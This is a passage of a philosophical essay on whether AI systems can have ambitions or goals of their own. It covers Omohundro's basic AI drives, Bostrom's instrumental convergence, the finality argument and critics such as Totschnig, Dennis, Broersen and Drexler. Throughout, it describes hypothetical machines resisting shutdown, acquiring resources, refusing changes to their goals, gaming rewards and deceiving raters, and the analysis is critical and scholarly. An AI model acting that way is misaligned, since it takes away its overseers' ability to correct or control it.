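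The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already made a similar argument in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), using the example of a robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games of chess as possible against good players. Unlike the chess engine, this robot acts in the wider world and can predict what will happen to it there. If someone unplugs it, it will win no more games, so it has a reason to prevent that. Money would buy it chess books and tutors, and more computing power would let it search further ahead, so it has a reason to acquire both. A better search algorithm takes effort to discover only once and then helps in every later game, so the robot has a reason to look for one early. Eventually it would have reason to redesign itself completely. Nothing in its utility function counts against theft or murder, and Omohundro compares the result to a "paranoid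 human sociopath fixated on chess".

The argument depends on what an agent must give up to gain intelligence or resources, as well as on its goals. Bostrom observes that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. He cites the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself to it and digests part of its own brain. Accumulating resources may also not be worthwhile for agents that can't gather and use them easily.

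Still, the robot would behave much like a junior clerk who intends to run the firm, and who also studies, saves, improves his methods and protects his position. The resemblance comes partly from the vocabulary. *The basic AI drives*, the earlier paper in which Omohundro (2008) introduced the idea, defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it, which implies no urge or feeling. *Instrumental succession*, a 2026 paper, notes that some critics nevertheless object to "drive", "want" and "try" because the words suggest desire. Bostrom avoids "drive" for this reason. He remarks that most people have good reason to file a tax return whatever else they want from life, but nobody would say that they have a drive to do it.

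If the robot in his example has an ambition, it is to win at chess, its final goal. It has no ambition to be rich. Armstrong notes that an AI accumulating power and resources would stop if it found a better way to reach its goals, so the robot's money-gathering is only evidence of how hard it is pursuing something else. The best reason for calling the final goal an ambition is that the robot is ready to reorganise its whole existence around it.

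### Why the goal would last

An ambition has to persist. Several writers on AI, including Omohundro, Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, argue that a machine would keep its final goal even if it could edit its own program. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls their reasoning the finality argument and presents two forms of it before disputing it.

The first form concerns consequences. A rational agent judges every possible action by its current final goal. Changing that goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it, so a rational agent will never change its final goal.

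Suppose, for example, that Omohundro's chess robot expects to win 9,000 games over its working life. An engineer offers to rewrite its utility function so that wins at checkers count too. The robot would then divide its time, winning 4,500 games of chess and, because checkers games are shorter, 6,000 of checkers. The new function would score that future at 10,500. But the robot has to decide using its current function, which counts only chess wins, so it refuses the change because its score would fall from 9,000 to 4,500.

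The second form relies on the definition of a final goal, not on predictions. An agent could have a reason to change its final goal only if the change served a higher goal. No goal ranks above the final one, so the agent can never have such a reason.

Both forms leave the agent free to change its lesser goals. Bostrom says that an intelligent agent will routinely revise them as it learns more, and that the argument applies only to final goals.

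If the argument is sound, a goal can be fixed in two ways. The chess engine keeps its goal because it cannot access the file that holds its three numbers. The robot can change its file but does not, and would try to stop anyone else from changing it. That makes the goal look more like the robot's own. But the robot defends the goal only because doing so serves the goal, not because it has examined the goal and approved of it.

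### One hundred paperclips

How hard an agent works depends on more than its goal. Suppose a factory owner tells a machine to make 100 paperclips, and its utility function is 1 if there are 100 good paperclips at the end and 0 otherwise. The machine makes them and is 99% sure it has succeeded. It might have miscounted, or one of the clips might be faulty. It could inspect the batch and replace any bad clip without losing any utility, which would raise the probability of success to 99.5%.

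A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Here the expected utility is just the probability of success, so the maximiser inspects the batch because doing so raises that probability from 0.99 to 0.995. If each further inspection halves the remaining doubt, the next two raise it to 0.9975 and 0.99875. The probability never reaches 1, so as long as inspecting has no downside, another inspection is always worth making. Bostrom uses a similar example with 32 paperclips and adds that the machine would keep acquiring resources to run its tests unless another action had a higher expected utility.

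A second machine has the same goal but stops once the probability of success reaches 95%. Decision theorists call this kind of agent a satisficer. At 99%, it has already passed its threshold, so it stops. The two machines define success the same way and assign it the same probability, and differ only in their decision rules.

If each inspection used up 0.002 of utility, the maximiser would stop after two, because the third would add only 0.00125.

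The maximiser's endless checking takes a great deal of effort, but it is hard to see as ambition. It is more like driving home five times to make sure the stove is off. A satisficer whose owner wanted a trillion paperclips would be a better candidate. To become 95% sure of success, it would have to find ore, build factories, keep them running for years and overcome whatever went wrong on the way.

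Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argues that instrumental convergence makes an agent seek influence only if its final goal is large enough in scale to benefit from influence, and only if the agent follows the reasoning to extreme conclusions. For example, someone who wants a coffee could be slightly more certain of getting one by ordering ten, but most people don't think of this because they are trying to get a coffee, not to maximise the probability of having one. Ngo later added that scale depends on both the goal and how the agent understands it. If putting a cup on a table somehow required world peace first, a normal person would leave the cup where it was.

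Ngo was asking when AI systems would become dangerous, and his condition fits power-seeking better than ambition. An ambitious goal can be difficult instead of large in scale. A mathematician who spends thirty years on one theorem has an ambition, even though the proof fills only a few pages and she doesn't want to influence anybody. But Ngo's point about understanding applies to both power-seeking and ambition, because a mathematician who would drop the theorem as soon as it became awkward doesn't have the ambition to prove it.

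### Do hard tasks produce persistent machines?

The maximiser and the satisficer are hypothetical, and engineers usually train modern AI systems rather than writing final goals into them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training on hard enough tasks will produce persistence anyway. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they ask whether an AI that tended to give up at obstacles could cure Alzheimer's disease. They concede that it might, if the cure turned out to be a simple drug, but they think curing ageing would require a system that works out what it needs to know, designs experiments and adapts its plans when they fail. Companies want systems that can solve such problems, so they will keep selecting for this behaviour whether or not they intend to.

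Yudkowsky and Soares support this with human evolution. People who persistently sought a hot meal or a sharper axe did better than people who sat and looked at the water, so natural selection left humans with strong desires for such things. They also mention o1, an OpenAI model that behaved in a driven way in a computer-security exercise, although it had been trained to solve puzzles in general, not to hack.

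Defenders of this view do not claim that the machine would feel determined. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, had no passion for chess. A machine could likewise pursue a cure doggedly without caring about patients in any way that people would recognise.

The argument is persuasive about behaviour within a task. A system that abandons a proof at the first failed step will score badly, so training will favour one that tries again. It is less clear that this persistence amounts to a lasting final goal. Nothing in the Erdős trial required GPT-6 Astra to keep pursuing a problem after its time ran out. Ngo also thinks systems trained mainly to answer questions could surpass human knowledge without developing goals of their own, just as the human visual system is very useful without being goal-directed. But he expects commercial pressure towards goal-directed systems,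 because an AI that can plan for years would be worth more to a company than one that cannot.

### The will to power

In *What AI Wants*, the philosopher Vincent Le makes a more radical claim, which he takes from Friedrich Nietzsche's notebooks of the 1880s. Any agent that pursues an end needs means, such as resources, ingenuity and greater intelligence, all of which Nietzsche calls power. To will any end is therefore also to will power. This is close to Bostrom's instrumental convergence, but Le then reverses the order of means and ends. He argues that because everything an agent could want requires power, the agent really wants power, and its particular goal is only an occasion for getting more. He expects a sufficiently advanced AI to recognise this and to treat paperclips, or whatever else its makers assigned, as a means to power for its own sake. He thinks it might even sacrifice itself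 if something more inventive could result.

If Le (2024) is right, every goal-directed agent has, without choosing it, the kind of ambition that people have traditionally praised and feared. His doctoral thesis, *Artificial Will*, contrasts this view with those of Bostrom and the philosopher Reza Negarestani, who thinks that a true intelligence must be free to reshape its own goals. Le thinks both model machines too closely on human values.

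The reversal doesn't follow from the premises. Every human project requires breathing, but it would be odd to conclude that people really want to breathe above all else. A clearer test would be to offer an advanced machine much more power on condition that it never use it to make paperclips. Bostrom's maximiser would refuse, since the power would be useless to it, and Le's machine would accept. We can't infer which of the two machines engineers would end up with from the fact that power is useful for making paperclips.

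The weaker claim, that willing an end involves seeking the power to achieve it, is more plausible but gives less support to the view that a fixed final goal is enough for ambition. The satisficer with its 100 paperclips needed some wire and a little electricity. If getting these counts as seeking power, then so does getting the water and heat to boil an egg, and seeking power in this sense doesn't show ambition.

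### Obstinacy

All this may seem to describe obstinacy. A person who went on making paperclips after every office on Earth had enough would strike us as mad, and reconsidering one's aims seems to be part of intelligence. Totschnig reports Bostrom's reply that a machine need not share human sensibilities and may value the consistency that people disparage as obstinacy. This reply defends the machine's rationality, but it does little to show that the machine has ambitions, because any stubborn person could say the same.

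People usually call someone obstinate when he sticks to a method that is plainly failing. The welding robot does this when it keeps tracing its path with no car there. The maximiser's goal is fixed, but it abandons any method as soon as it finds a better one. In that respect it is more flexible than most ambitious people, whose habits and pride make them slower to change their methods.

The maximiser is stubborn about its end, but a person can be stubborn about an end and still have an ambition. Pettigrove's collector of twine, for example, has a misguided ambition. The maximiser's obstinacy may likewise be a reason to call its ambition bad or foolish without being a reason to deny that it has one.

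Unlike a person, the maximiser can persist without sacrificing anything else it values. The clerk who means to run the firm gives up evenings, friendships and perhaps a few scruples, all of which he also values. Others admire or dislike him partly because he went on despite these losses. The maximiser values only paperclips, and whatever it gives up, it gives up to get more of them. It meets obstacles, but nothing tempts it to abandon its goal. This makes its persistence more reliable than the clerk's but also less of an achievement.

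The same difference affects whether a goal is the agent's own. Armstrong's informal test for whether an agent has a goal is whether it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If a system ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, ice cream is among its goals. The maximiser passes this test, but so does a thermostat that brings a room to 20 degrees on both hot and cold mornings. A defender of the fixed-goal view can reply that the maximiser's goal governs everything it does, and that the girl who spent forty years on the family farm didn't choose her goal either. But she also cared about other things, any of which might have led her to give up the farm.

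## The view that a general intelligence would revise the goal it was given

Totschnig argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world, including itself, may well change its final goal as that understanding grows. He claims only that nobody can rule out such an AI, not that anyone could build one today. He thinks the idea of a paperclip maximiser that understands chemistry, engineering and human psychology better than anyone alive, yet never doubts that paperclips are worth making, rests on a mistake about what goals are.

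His notion of full autonomy comes from Immanuel Kant, who described an autonomous agent as one that gives itself the law. A fully autonomous agent might decide by itself to pursue knowledge or justice. According to the finality argument, no rational agent would change its final goal in this way, because doing so would make it less likely to achieve its current one.

### Two objections that Totschnig sets aside

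People sometimes change their ultimate goals. A woman who has given years to a political cause may leave it to devote herself to her family, which raises the question of why a machine could not do something similar. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others reply that she never had a final goal. Evolution and society left her with a jumble of instincts and influences, and different ones prevail at different times. Engineers can give a machine a single, well-defined utility function, so the finality argument can apply to the machine even if it doesn't apply to her. Totschnig accepts that this description of the woman probably fits some people some of the time.

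Totschnig also sets aside the argument that an agent unable to reconsider its final goal is obstinate and so lacks a mark of intelligence. The physicist Max Tegmark has suggested that creatures may become more inclined to change their goals as they become more intelligent. Bostrom replies that a superintelligence need not share even the values that people associate with wisdom, such as scientific curiosity, concern for others and humility. Totschnig grants that this reply has some force, because we know only one kind of intelligence well and cannot easily tell which of its features are peculiar to humans.

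*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025), which argues for human oversight, cites Totschnig against people who think full autonomy is unattainable, but leaves out these concessions. It relies mostly on the point about intelligence, which he considers inconclusive.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) draws the opposite conclusion from that point. He suggests that people try one life goal after another because they cannot see clearly what they want, whereas the maximiser can and so has no reason to experiment. His nearest human comparison is a drug addict who robs his poor mother to pay for heroin. The addict is single-minded, but few people would consider him a good example of clear thinking about goals.

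### When an object counts as a paperclip

Totschnig's main objection is that the finality argument treats an agent's beliefs and its final goals as separate. They do seem separate in today's machines. Engineers could reprogram a self-driving car to knock over every stop sign in town, and because the car learns only about road traffic, it would never learn anything that calls that goal into question. Totschnig thinks a general intelligence could learn such things, both about what its goal means and about whether the goal is valid.

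He draws on the philosopher Steve Petersen's *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) when discussing meaning. Petersen asks whether a machine told to maximise paperclips should count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they would snap in use. He also imagines objects identical to ordinary paperclips that nobody could ever use, because the machine has turned all the paper and people into more of them. If a paperclip must have some chance of clipping paper, the machine has a reason to leave some paper and some people alone.

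Petersen thinks programmers could not settle all such questions in advance, so the machine would have to work out its goal for itself. He expects it to look for the interpretation that fits best with everything else it believes and wants. The machine could guess why its designers wanted paperclips, and would treat their purposes as evidence about its own goal. He argues that the same reasoning would lead it to take other people's goals into account. He puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%.

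Totschnig allows one possible exception, a goal that specifies an alloy, a shape and a range of sizes, each to a stated tolerance, and so might leave the machine nothing to interpret. He thinks even this goal could shift, because people define technical terms using other terms. The metre, for example, is the distance that light travels through a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second, a definition that relies on physicists' understanding of light, vacuums and seconds. If their theories turned out to be wrong or confused, the machine would have to reinterpret the specification or abandon it as meaningless.

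Goals stated in terms of discarded science show what this would be like. Suppose an eighteenth-century chemist left his heirs instructions to collect as much phlogiston as possible. Chemists of the time thought that burning things released this substance. His heirs could read the instructions as he meant them and conclude that nobody can carry them out, or ask what he would have wanted if he had known about oxygen. Totschnig says that a goal mentioning the aether, which physicists once thought carried light, would raise the same difficulty. He compares this difficulty to the long dispute over how to interpret a political constitution.

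He concludes that designers cannot foresee how a general AI will understand the goal they gave it. He would count a machine that reinterprets its goal as fully autonomous for all practical purposes, even if the wording of the goal never changed.

### Does reinterpreting a goal amount to choosing one?

An agent's goal may no longer be well defined once the agent adopts a better model of its environment. de Blanc (2011) calls this an "ontological crisis" in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, where an agent's "ontology" is its model of its environment, including the things and states it takes to exist. For example, an agent might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, it can no longer determine which states satisfy its goal.

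De Blanc's proposal is to translate the new model into the old one. Suppose *U* is the agent's utility function, which gives a number to each state in the old model, and φ translates a new state into an old one. The agent can then value a new state *s* at *U*(φ(*s*)). Where the translation is uncertain, φ gives a probability for each old state, and the agent takes the average:

value of *s* = sum over old states *o* of P(*o* given *s*) × *U*(*o*)

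De Blanc's program searches for two translations, one from the old model to the new and one back, with the smallest total mismatch between the models' predictions. If the agent translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same forecast as it would by using the new model directly. The same should hold in reverse, and the two models should agree on what the agent will see.

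He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, the new second place to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It split the middle place almost equally between the old second and third. The right end therefore kept its value of 1 and every other place had a value of 0, so the agent still goes to the right end.

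The same translation has a stranger result if the goal was to stand in the second place from the left. That place would still be worth 1, but the agent would also value the new middle place at about 0.5, even though that place did not exist in its earlier picture of the world.

However, the agent would not have chosen this value. The number follows from a utility function and a translation rule that the designer wrote, and de Blanc even imagines producing all the translations with the rule before anyone switches the agent on. The result might surprise the designer, but Totschnig is too quick to conclude that when designers cannot predict an outcome, the agent determined it. Nobody can predict all of a chess engine's moves either, and this doesn't show that the engine decided to value winning.

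The limits of de Blanc's method also support Totschnig's argument. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it applies only to models with a finite number of states and would take too much computation for large ones. A general AI could therefore face a crisis that its designers had given it no rule for resolving. According to the finality argument, it should judge each option by its current goal, but that goal is what has become unclear. The maximiser cannot decide whether useless clips count by asking which answer would produce more paperclips, because that depends on whether useless clips count. In a passage that Totschnig quotes, Bostrom thinks an AI might go through such crises, and says it is an open question how to keep one essentially unchanging value in charge throughout.

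If an accident of its programming determined how the machine read its goal, the machine would not have chosen anything. It is harder to say whether it chose if it weighed the possible readings against its other beliefs and aims. Petersen's later paper, *Machines learning values* (2020), discusses Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, who comes to prefer spreading good cheer to hoarding money. One could say that Scrooge acquired a new final goal, or that he always wanted to be happy and learned what happiness consists of. Bostrom prefers the second kind of description for machines. He imagines an AI told to realise the values described in a sealed envelope. Its guesses about the contents would change, but its goal would stay the same.

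Somebody has already written down the answer in the envelope, but Scrooge has no such answer about happiness. Petersen thinks there is no sharp line between discovering what such a vague goal requires and settling on a more definite one. That is plausible for happiness but less so for paperclips. A machine might reasonably decide that staples count or that useless clips don't, but no reading of "paperclip" would lead it to compose music. Reinterpretation gives the machine some discretion, like that of a judge interpreting a constitution other people wrote. In Petersen's version, reinterpretation also tends to lead the machine back to what its designers wanted, so it is an odd basis for claiming that the machine chose its own goal.

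Petersen also warns about what he calls "thinkful wishing", in which people come to want what they already have, like someone who decides that the grapes he couldn't reach were probably sour. It reverses wishful thinking, in which people come to believe that the world is as they want it to be. A machine free to reinterpret its goal might settle on a reading that was easy to satisfy. None of these writers discusses ambition, but thinkful wishing seems a clear danger to it. If a machine told to cure ageing came to interpret this as publishing a good review of the research, it would keep the wording of its goal but lose the ambition. If it instead gradually came to see what curing ageing involved, and kept working at the hard version, it would be closer to Callard's aspirant, whose grasp of a value improves as she pursues it.

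### Would a machine want its goal to be justified?

Totschnig thinks the second half of his objection is beyond dispute. He argues that a general intelligence would understand what a goal is, as well as what its own goal meant. It would therefore know that an agent has reason to pursue a goal only if the goal serves some value or principle. He concludes that it would adopt a goal from its designers only if the goal seemed valid in light of values it recognised.

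The new goal would depend on where values come from, and Totschnig considers four possible sources: the objective world, an agent's own reason, its evolution or its subjective will. He thinks that, whichever is right, a general AI would change its original goal once it found values there. He also thinks this explains why people sometimes reorient their lives. The woman who left politics for her family may have done so because she came to a different view of what makes anything valuable, not because her mind is messy.

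Totschnig ends by calling the fear of a paperclip AI unfounded. This is a much stronger claim than the possibility he set out to defend, and it holds only if the machine cares whether its goal is justified.

Knowing that people justify their goals by their values doesn't by itself give an agent that concern. An anthropologist can know which vows a religious order regards as binding without feeling bound by them. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that a superintelligence might write excellent ethics papers and still have no motive to do what they recommend. It could also reconsider its goal of making paperclips without any motive to change it.

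Totschnig could answer that recognising a value is different from knowing what other people value, because anyone who sincerely recognises a value is moved by it to some degree. Philosophers call the corresponding view about moral judgements internalism. Dung's discussion of internalism shows the limits of this answer. If sincere judgement requires motivation, then a machine that says killing is wrong while turning people into paperclips is not sincerely judging that killing is wrong, but this doesn't settle whether such a machine could exist. Similarly, if recognising a value includes being moved by it, a machine could understand all of human ethics without recognising a single value in Totschnig's sense.

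Totschnig's premise about goals also faces the regress objection, this time about what makes a value valid. He could stop the regress by saying that some values need no support, but then he would have to explain why making paperclips could not be one of them for a machine. People also don't always look for support for their values, as Joan's career in medieval Welsh shows.

Bostrom's warning against assuming that a superintelligence would share human values applies here. He was thinking of values such as curiosity and benevolence, but wanting one's goals to be justified may be another human trait. People have to defend what they do to parents, colleagues and voters, which might be why an unsupported goal bothers them. Totschnig replies that his opponents make the reverse mistake of picturing a future general intelligence as one of today's computer programs, which blindly carry out whatever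 task they receive. Segerdahl (2022), who edits a research-ethics blog, has the impression, which he says may be wrong, that this replaces one human self-image with a supposedly better one. He asks whether projecting the right self-image onto future AI is a sensible aim. He does identify a weakness on both sides, since neither has a non-human general intelligence to examine.

The philosophers Müller and Cannon also argue that a general intelligence could revise its goals. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, they reconstruct the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity from two premises. The first is that superintelligence is possible and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They object that the first premise concerns general intelligence, while the second concerns only skill at achieving goals. They ask why a superintelligence told to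 win at the board game Go, if it can work out that it might bribe its opponent, would stop thinking before it considered whether winning was worth pursuing.

Häggström answers that it wouldn't have to stop. The machine could compare its goal with others, but its only standard for judging them is the number of games won. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser could not see that preserving ecosystems was worthier than making paperclips. Häggström replied that a machine that switched for this reason would never have been a paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, and then to pursue that.

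This reply defends the finality argument partly by redescribing every counterexample. It does not settle which of the two machines engineers would build, and the second is roughly what Totschnig has in mind. Häggström also concedes that his reasoning might fail if there are objective moral truths, because "better" could then mean more than "better by the machine's present goal".

He does accept one kind of real change. Suppose a far more powerful AI can read the maximiser's program and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximiser refuses, the other AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If it obeys, the other AI will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximiser obeys because that leads to more paperclips. It has changed its final goal to serve the old one, so it hasn't judged ecosystems to be worth preserving.

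Dung offers two explanations of why people might revise their goals when machines would not. Humans' final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise either. Or intelligence and goals may be connected in humans but separate in machines. In reinforcement learning, engineers can train a system to be very good at earning almost any reward, and some game-playing systems have learned to circle indefinitely, collecting points instead of playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether engineers could use just any reward to train a system with broad real-world abilities. If they could not, learning to understand the world might also restrict which goals a machine could end up with, which would partly support Totschnig's argument.

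Applied to ambition, Totschnig's conclusion would undermine the maximiser as an example. The maximiser could have a lasting ambition to make paperclips only if it found them worth making, and a narrow system such as the chess engine could never consider whether its goal was worthwhile. This is an inference, since Totschnig doesn't write about ambition. The goal would not have to change, however. A general AI could reasonably be said to have an ambition if it examined the task its designers gave it, found it worthwhile by values that motivated it, and pursued it for decades. This would satisfy even Deutsch's requirement, provided the AI could have judged the task not worthwhile and acted on that judgment.

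### Dennis on imperfect reasoners

The computer scientist Louise Dennis wrote *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), a commentary published alongside Totschnig's paper. She agrees with him that AIs may well change their utility functions, but for different reasons, and she doubts that an agent needs that ability to be fully autonomous. She also finds it hard to imagine a superintelligence that could never loosen its concept of a paperclip, but adds that failing to imagine one doesn't show that none could exist.

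Her first reason is that no agent can predict the results of its actions perfectly, because a perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality. An agent might therefore alter its utility function through an action that it expected to leave the function unchanged. This is a sound point about prediction, but the agent would not have decided on its new goal, just as the chess engine with the faulty file did not decide on its own.

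The second reason is that real systems may not always choose the action with the highest expected utility. When time or memory is short, an agent may do better to accept a good enough plan quickly than to keep searching for the best one. An agent may also prefer a safe action with a modest reward to a risky one with a higher expected reward, or follow a logical rule that overrides reward. Dennis argues that such agents might sometimes change their utility functions deliberately.

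Omohundro's chess robot shows how a limited agent could change its goal. As a maximiser, the robot refused to let an engineer make it care about checkers too. Suppose it instead accepts the first plan it finds that promises at least 4,000 chess wins. The engineer's offer promises 4,500, so the robot will accept if it considers that offer first. The finality argument fails for this robot, but the robot has no reason to prefer its new goal, and it would have kept its old goal if it had considered doing that first. Dennis shows that limited agents could change their goals, but not that they would do so because they saw something wrong with the old ones.

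Heylighen (2026) takes the problem of limited computation further in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He argues that the possible outcomes of acting in the real world multiply too fast for any physical computer to evaluate them all with a complete utility function, so intelligence cannot work without a sense of what matters. He thinks large language models get that sense from human writing. But a chess engine cannot evaluate every continuation either, and it still pursues a win by approximation. Heylighen's conclusion also does little to support Totschnig's view. Heylighen holds that language models have no goals of their own and take them from their users' prompts, so such a machine would be flexible because it had no goal of its own to revise.

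### Goals that an agent can achieve

Dennis points out that not all AI researchers think of goals as quantities to maximise. In AI planning and in research on cognitive agents, a goal is usually a description of a state of the world, which the agent either brings about or doesn't. A planning agent would aim for enough paperclips rather than as many as possible. It need not have a final goal, and researchers have studied how such agents should choose which goal to pursue next. But Dennis concedes that researchers have no widely accepted method for letting an agent add new goals to the set it chooses from, so these agents are not fully autonomous in Totschnig's sense either.

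On Burton's account, the ambitious character sets a new goal after each success. The maximiser never reaches that point because it never finishes its goal. Planning agents differ in that they can finish a goal, but without a way to add goals, they can only move on to the next one their designers provided. They would look ambitious only if the designers had happened to list the goals from easiest to hardest.

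### Paperclips in the service of humanity

In Dennis's most important example, an agent has two levels of utility function. The higher one measures how well the agent serves humanity, and the lower one counts paperclips. When the agent judges that the world has enough paperclips, the higher function selects a new lower one, which counts some other useful object.

Suppose the agent runs a factory that can make paperclips or bandages. In the first week, an hour of paperclip production helps 50 people, while an hour of bandage production helps 10. As offices stock up, the number helped by an hour of paperclip production falls to 20, then 10, then 4. Once it drops below 10, the agent measures its success in bandages instead of paperclips. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser would never do this, because every hour spent on bandages would mean fewer paperclips.

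Paperclips were an instrumental goal throughout, so the agent did not revise its final goal, though it might seem to have done so to someone who watched only the production line. The case therefore does not affect the finality argument. Dennis expects Totschnig to object that the agent still lacks full autonomy because it cannot alter or drop its top-level function.

She is not convinced, because an agent that took up and dropped projects as human needs changed would strike many people as fully autonomous. She sees no clear reason to call its autonomy weak until philosophers agree on what autonomy means. She also does not think it matters whether programmers represent the agent's values as numbers or as symbolic rules, like those of a proposed "ethical governor" that could veto an autonomous weapon's choice of target.

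Seeming independent to other people is weak evidence that an agent is independent, because a navigation program that found surprising routes might seem so too to someone who didn't know who had set its destination. Dennis has a better argument, about where values come from. On some of the accounts Totschnig considers, an agent cannot change its values once it has acquired them, because they are facts about the world or part of what it is to be intelligent. His fully autonomous AI could then have a highest standard that it cannot change, just as hers does. The remaining difference is that his AI found its own values, while hers got them from its designers, and Dennis notes that Totschnig never clearly says whether this difference is essential.

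Her view has a consequence for ambition, although again she doesn't draw it. An agent that served humanity for decades, through paperclips, bandages and whatever people needed next, could have one large ambition that survived many changes of project. Giving up paperclips would not mean giving up the ambition, just as a researcher can give up a failed drug and still aim to cure the disease. Because "serving humanity" is so vague, the agent would also have to decide most of what a person decides in a career, including whom to help first and what to sacrifice. It could not decide that humanity was not worth serving, but many people with admirable ambitions could not seriously decide that either.

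## The view that a machine's goals belong to its designers

Totschnig and Dennis disagree about whether a machine could change its goal, but both assume that it has one. Other writers deny this. In their view, a chess engine doesn't want to win any more than a pocket calculator wants the right answer, and the goal people attribute to the engine belongs to whoever built it. If they are right, the engine lacks the mark of ownership however well it plays, and so does the paperclip maximiser.

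People give three arguments that a machine's goals belong to its designers. One is about what a program is, another is about what engineers select for when they train a system, and the third is about what a creature needs before it can want anything.

### A search through a space that people defined

Jan Broersen, who studies logic and AI at Utrecht University, gave the first argument in *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, a 2018 post on the blog of his project, Responsible Intelligent Systems. He was answering Omohundro's argument about the chess robot. Broersen points out that every AI system so far searches a set of possibilities that people defined, using an algorithm that people chose. For a chess program, that set is the game of chess. He writes that the program that looks for winning moves "has no goals: we have". He thinks it makes no difference whether programmers write the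 rules by hand or train a neural network, because both are ways of finding good strategies within the same game.

Broersen puts more weight on a second point, which he thinks holds even if we agree to talk as though programs had goals. A goal has meaning only within the search space for which people defined it. A chess program can assess moves and positions, but buying a faster computer is neither, so the program cannot rate it as a good or bad way to win. If engineers widened the space to include actions outside the game, the program might well find the tactics Omohundro fears. Broersen thinks this should surprise nobody, just as people who teach chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants should not be surprised when it kills its opponent.

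Broersen is right about the chess engine. But Omohundro stipulates that his robot acts in the wider world, so they are largely talking about different machines. Broersen's point also gets weaker as the space grows. The designers of an agent that writes and runs computer commands have defined its space only in the sense that whoever chose the letters of the alphabet defined the space of possible books.

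It is also unclear who "we" are. Suppose a father sets up an old chess program to play his six-year-old daughter, and hopes that she wins. The programmers retired years ago and don't know the game is happening. The program finds a checkmate in three moves and plays it. No person wanted the program to win this game, so the goal of winning it did not belong to a person. Broersen could reply that there is no goal here, only a mechanism that once served one, like a mousetrap in an abandoned house. That position is consistent, but it implies that the machine's goal belongs to nobody rather than to its designers.

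Training makes the gap wider. The agent in the maze may have learned simply to go right, which nobody wanted. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Nate Soares uses human evolution to argue that an AI that mostly does what people want during training might not want those things at all once it became more capable. If that happened, the designers' goal would no longer explain what the machine did.

### What training selects for

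In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2025) argues that people expect a clever machine to have the drives of an evolved creature because every intelligence they knew before AI had evolved. Natural selection acts on whole organisms, which either reproduce or do not. Drexler infers that every mental capacity in an animal exists because it supported survival and reproduction.

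AI developers instead adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, to reduce its errors on a set of tasks. They keep the designs and training methods that produce useful models. They never reward a system for continuing to exist. Drexler concludes that current systems have "responsive agency", meaning they apply their intelligence to a task when someone gives them one. He adds that a system trained to win a game has not been trained to want to play it often, or at all. Omohundro's robot differs on this point because its utility function counts the number of games it wins.

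Drexler also doubts that an AI system involves a lasting individual that could want things. An organism has to stay alive continuously, whereas engineers can copy an AI system, start it when they need it and leave it idle without harming it. Many products combine several models, some of which run only for a moment. Copies of a system may also pool what each has learned, so that knowledge persists even though no single entity does. This matters because an ambition has to last. But a research institute can pursue a cure for sixty years while its entire staff changes, so a long pursuit may not require a single lasting individual.

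In January 2026, Drexler revised the essay and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. In the new version, he accepts that AI systems can and do behave in goal-directed ways. He thinks some of this is mimicry, since language models learn from text by and about people who value their lives, seek power and make long-term plans. He also accepts that design choices could produce systems that pursue goals persistently, which he calls "contingent agency". But he claims that foundational drives to survive do not arise by default from current methods. That claim is easier to defend than the original title, but it gives much less support to the view that a machine's goals are never its own. Drexler says he needs to show only that some capable systems can do without dangerous goals of their own, and showing that would not rule out other systems having goals of their own.

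The philosopher Maarten Boudry cites Drexler in *What Does AI Want?* (2026) and goes further, arguing that people use "goal" for two different things. Evolved creatures have "non-negotiable, context-invariant drives" tied to a sense of self, while a program has a narrow target that depends on its context. He uses deception as an example. A moth whose wing markings fool birds understands nothing about them, but the genes for those markings spread if the trick works, so the genes have something at stake. A language model gains nothing comparable by misleading a user, and Boudry concludes that it only appears to deceive. He says the model will sit idle forever if nobody asks it anything. One of his readers objected that agents already pursue goals for about an hour and will soon do so for much longer.

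The moth is a less helpful example than it looks, because training can also favour deception. If raters give a misleading answer a high score, the learning rule makes similar answers more likely, much as a successful trick makes the moth's genes more common. Boudry avoids this problem by speaking only of models that have finished training. But in *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich grant that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection. They compare it with domestication, in which breeders favour docile animals, and they expect selfish machines only if AIs begin to reproduce without human supervision.

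Domestication poses a difficulty for the view that selected goals belong to the selector. Breeders gave sheepdogs their urge to herd, but when a sheepdog rounds up children, the urge is the dog's. The breeders have no interest in herding those children, and may have died a century ago. Boudry could answer that breeders reshaped drives that wolves already had, while engineers start with nothing. That difference may be important, but it concerns what the animal was like before breeding, not who did the selecting.

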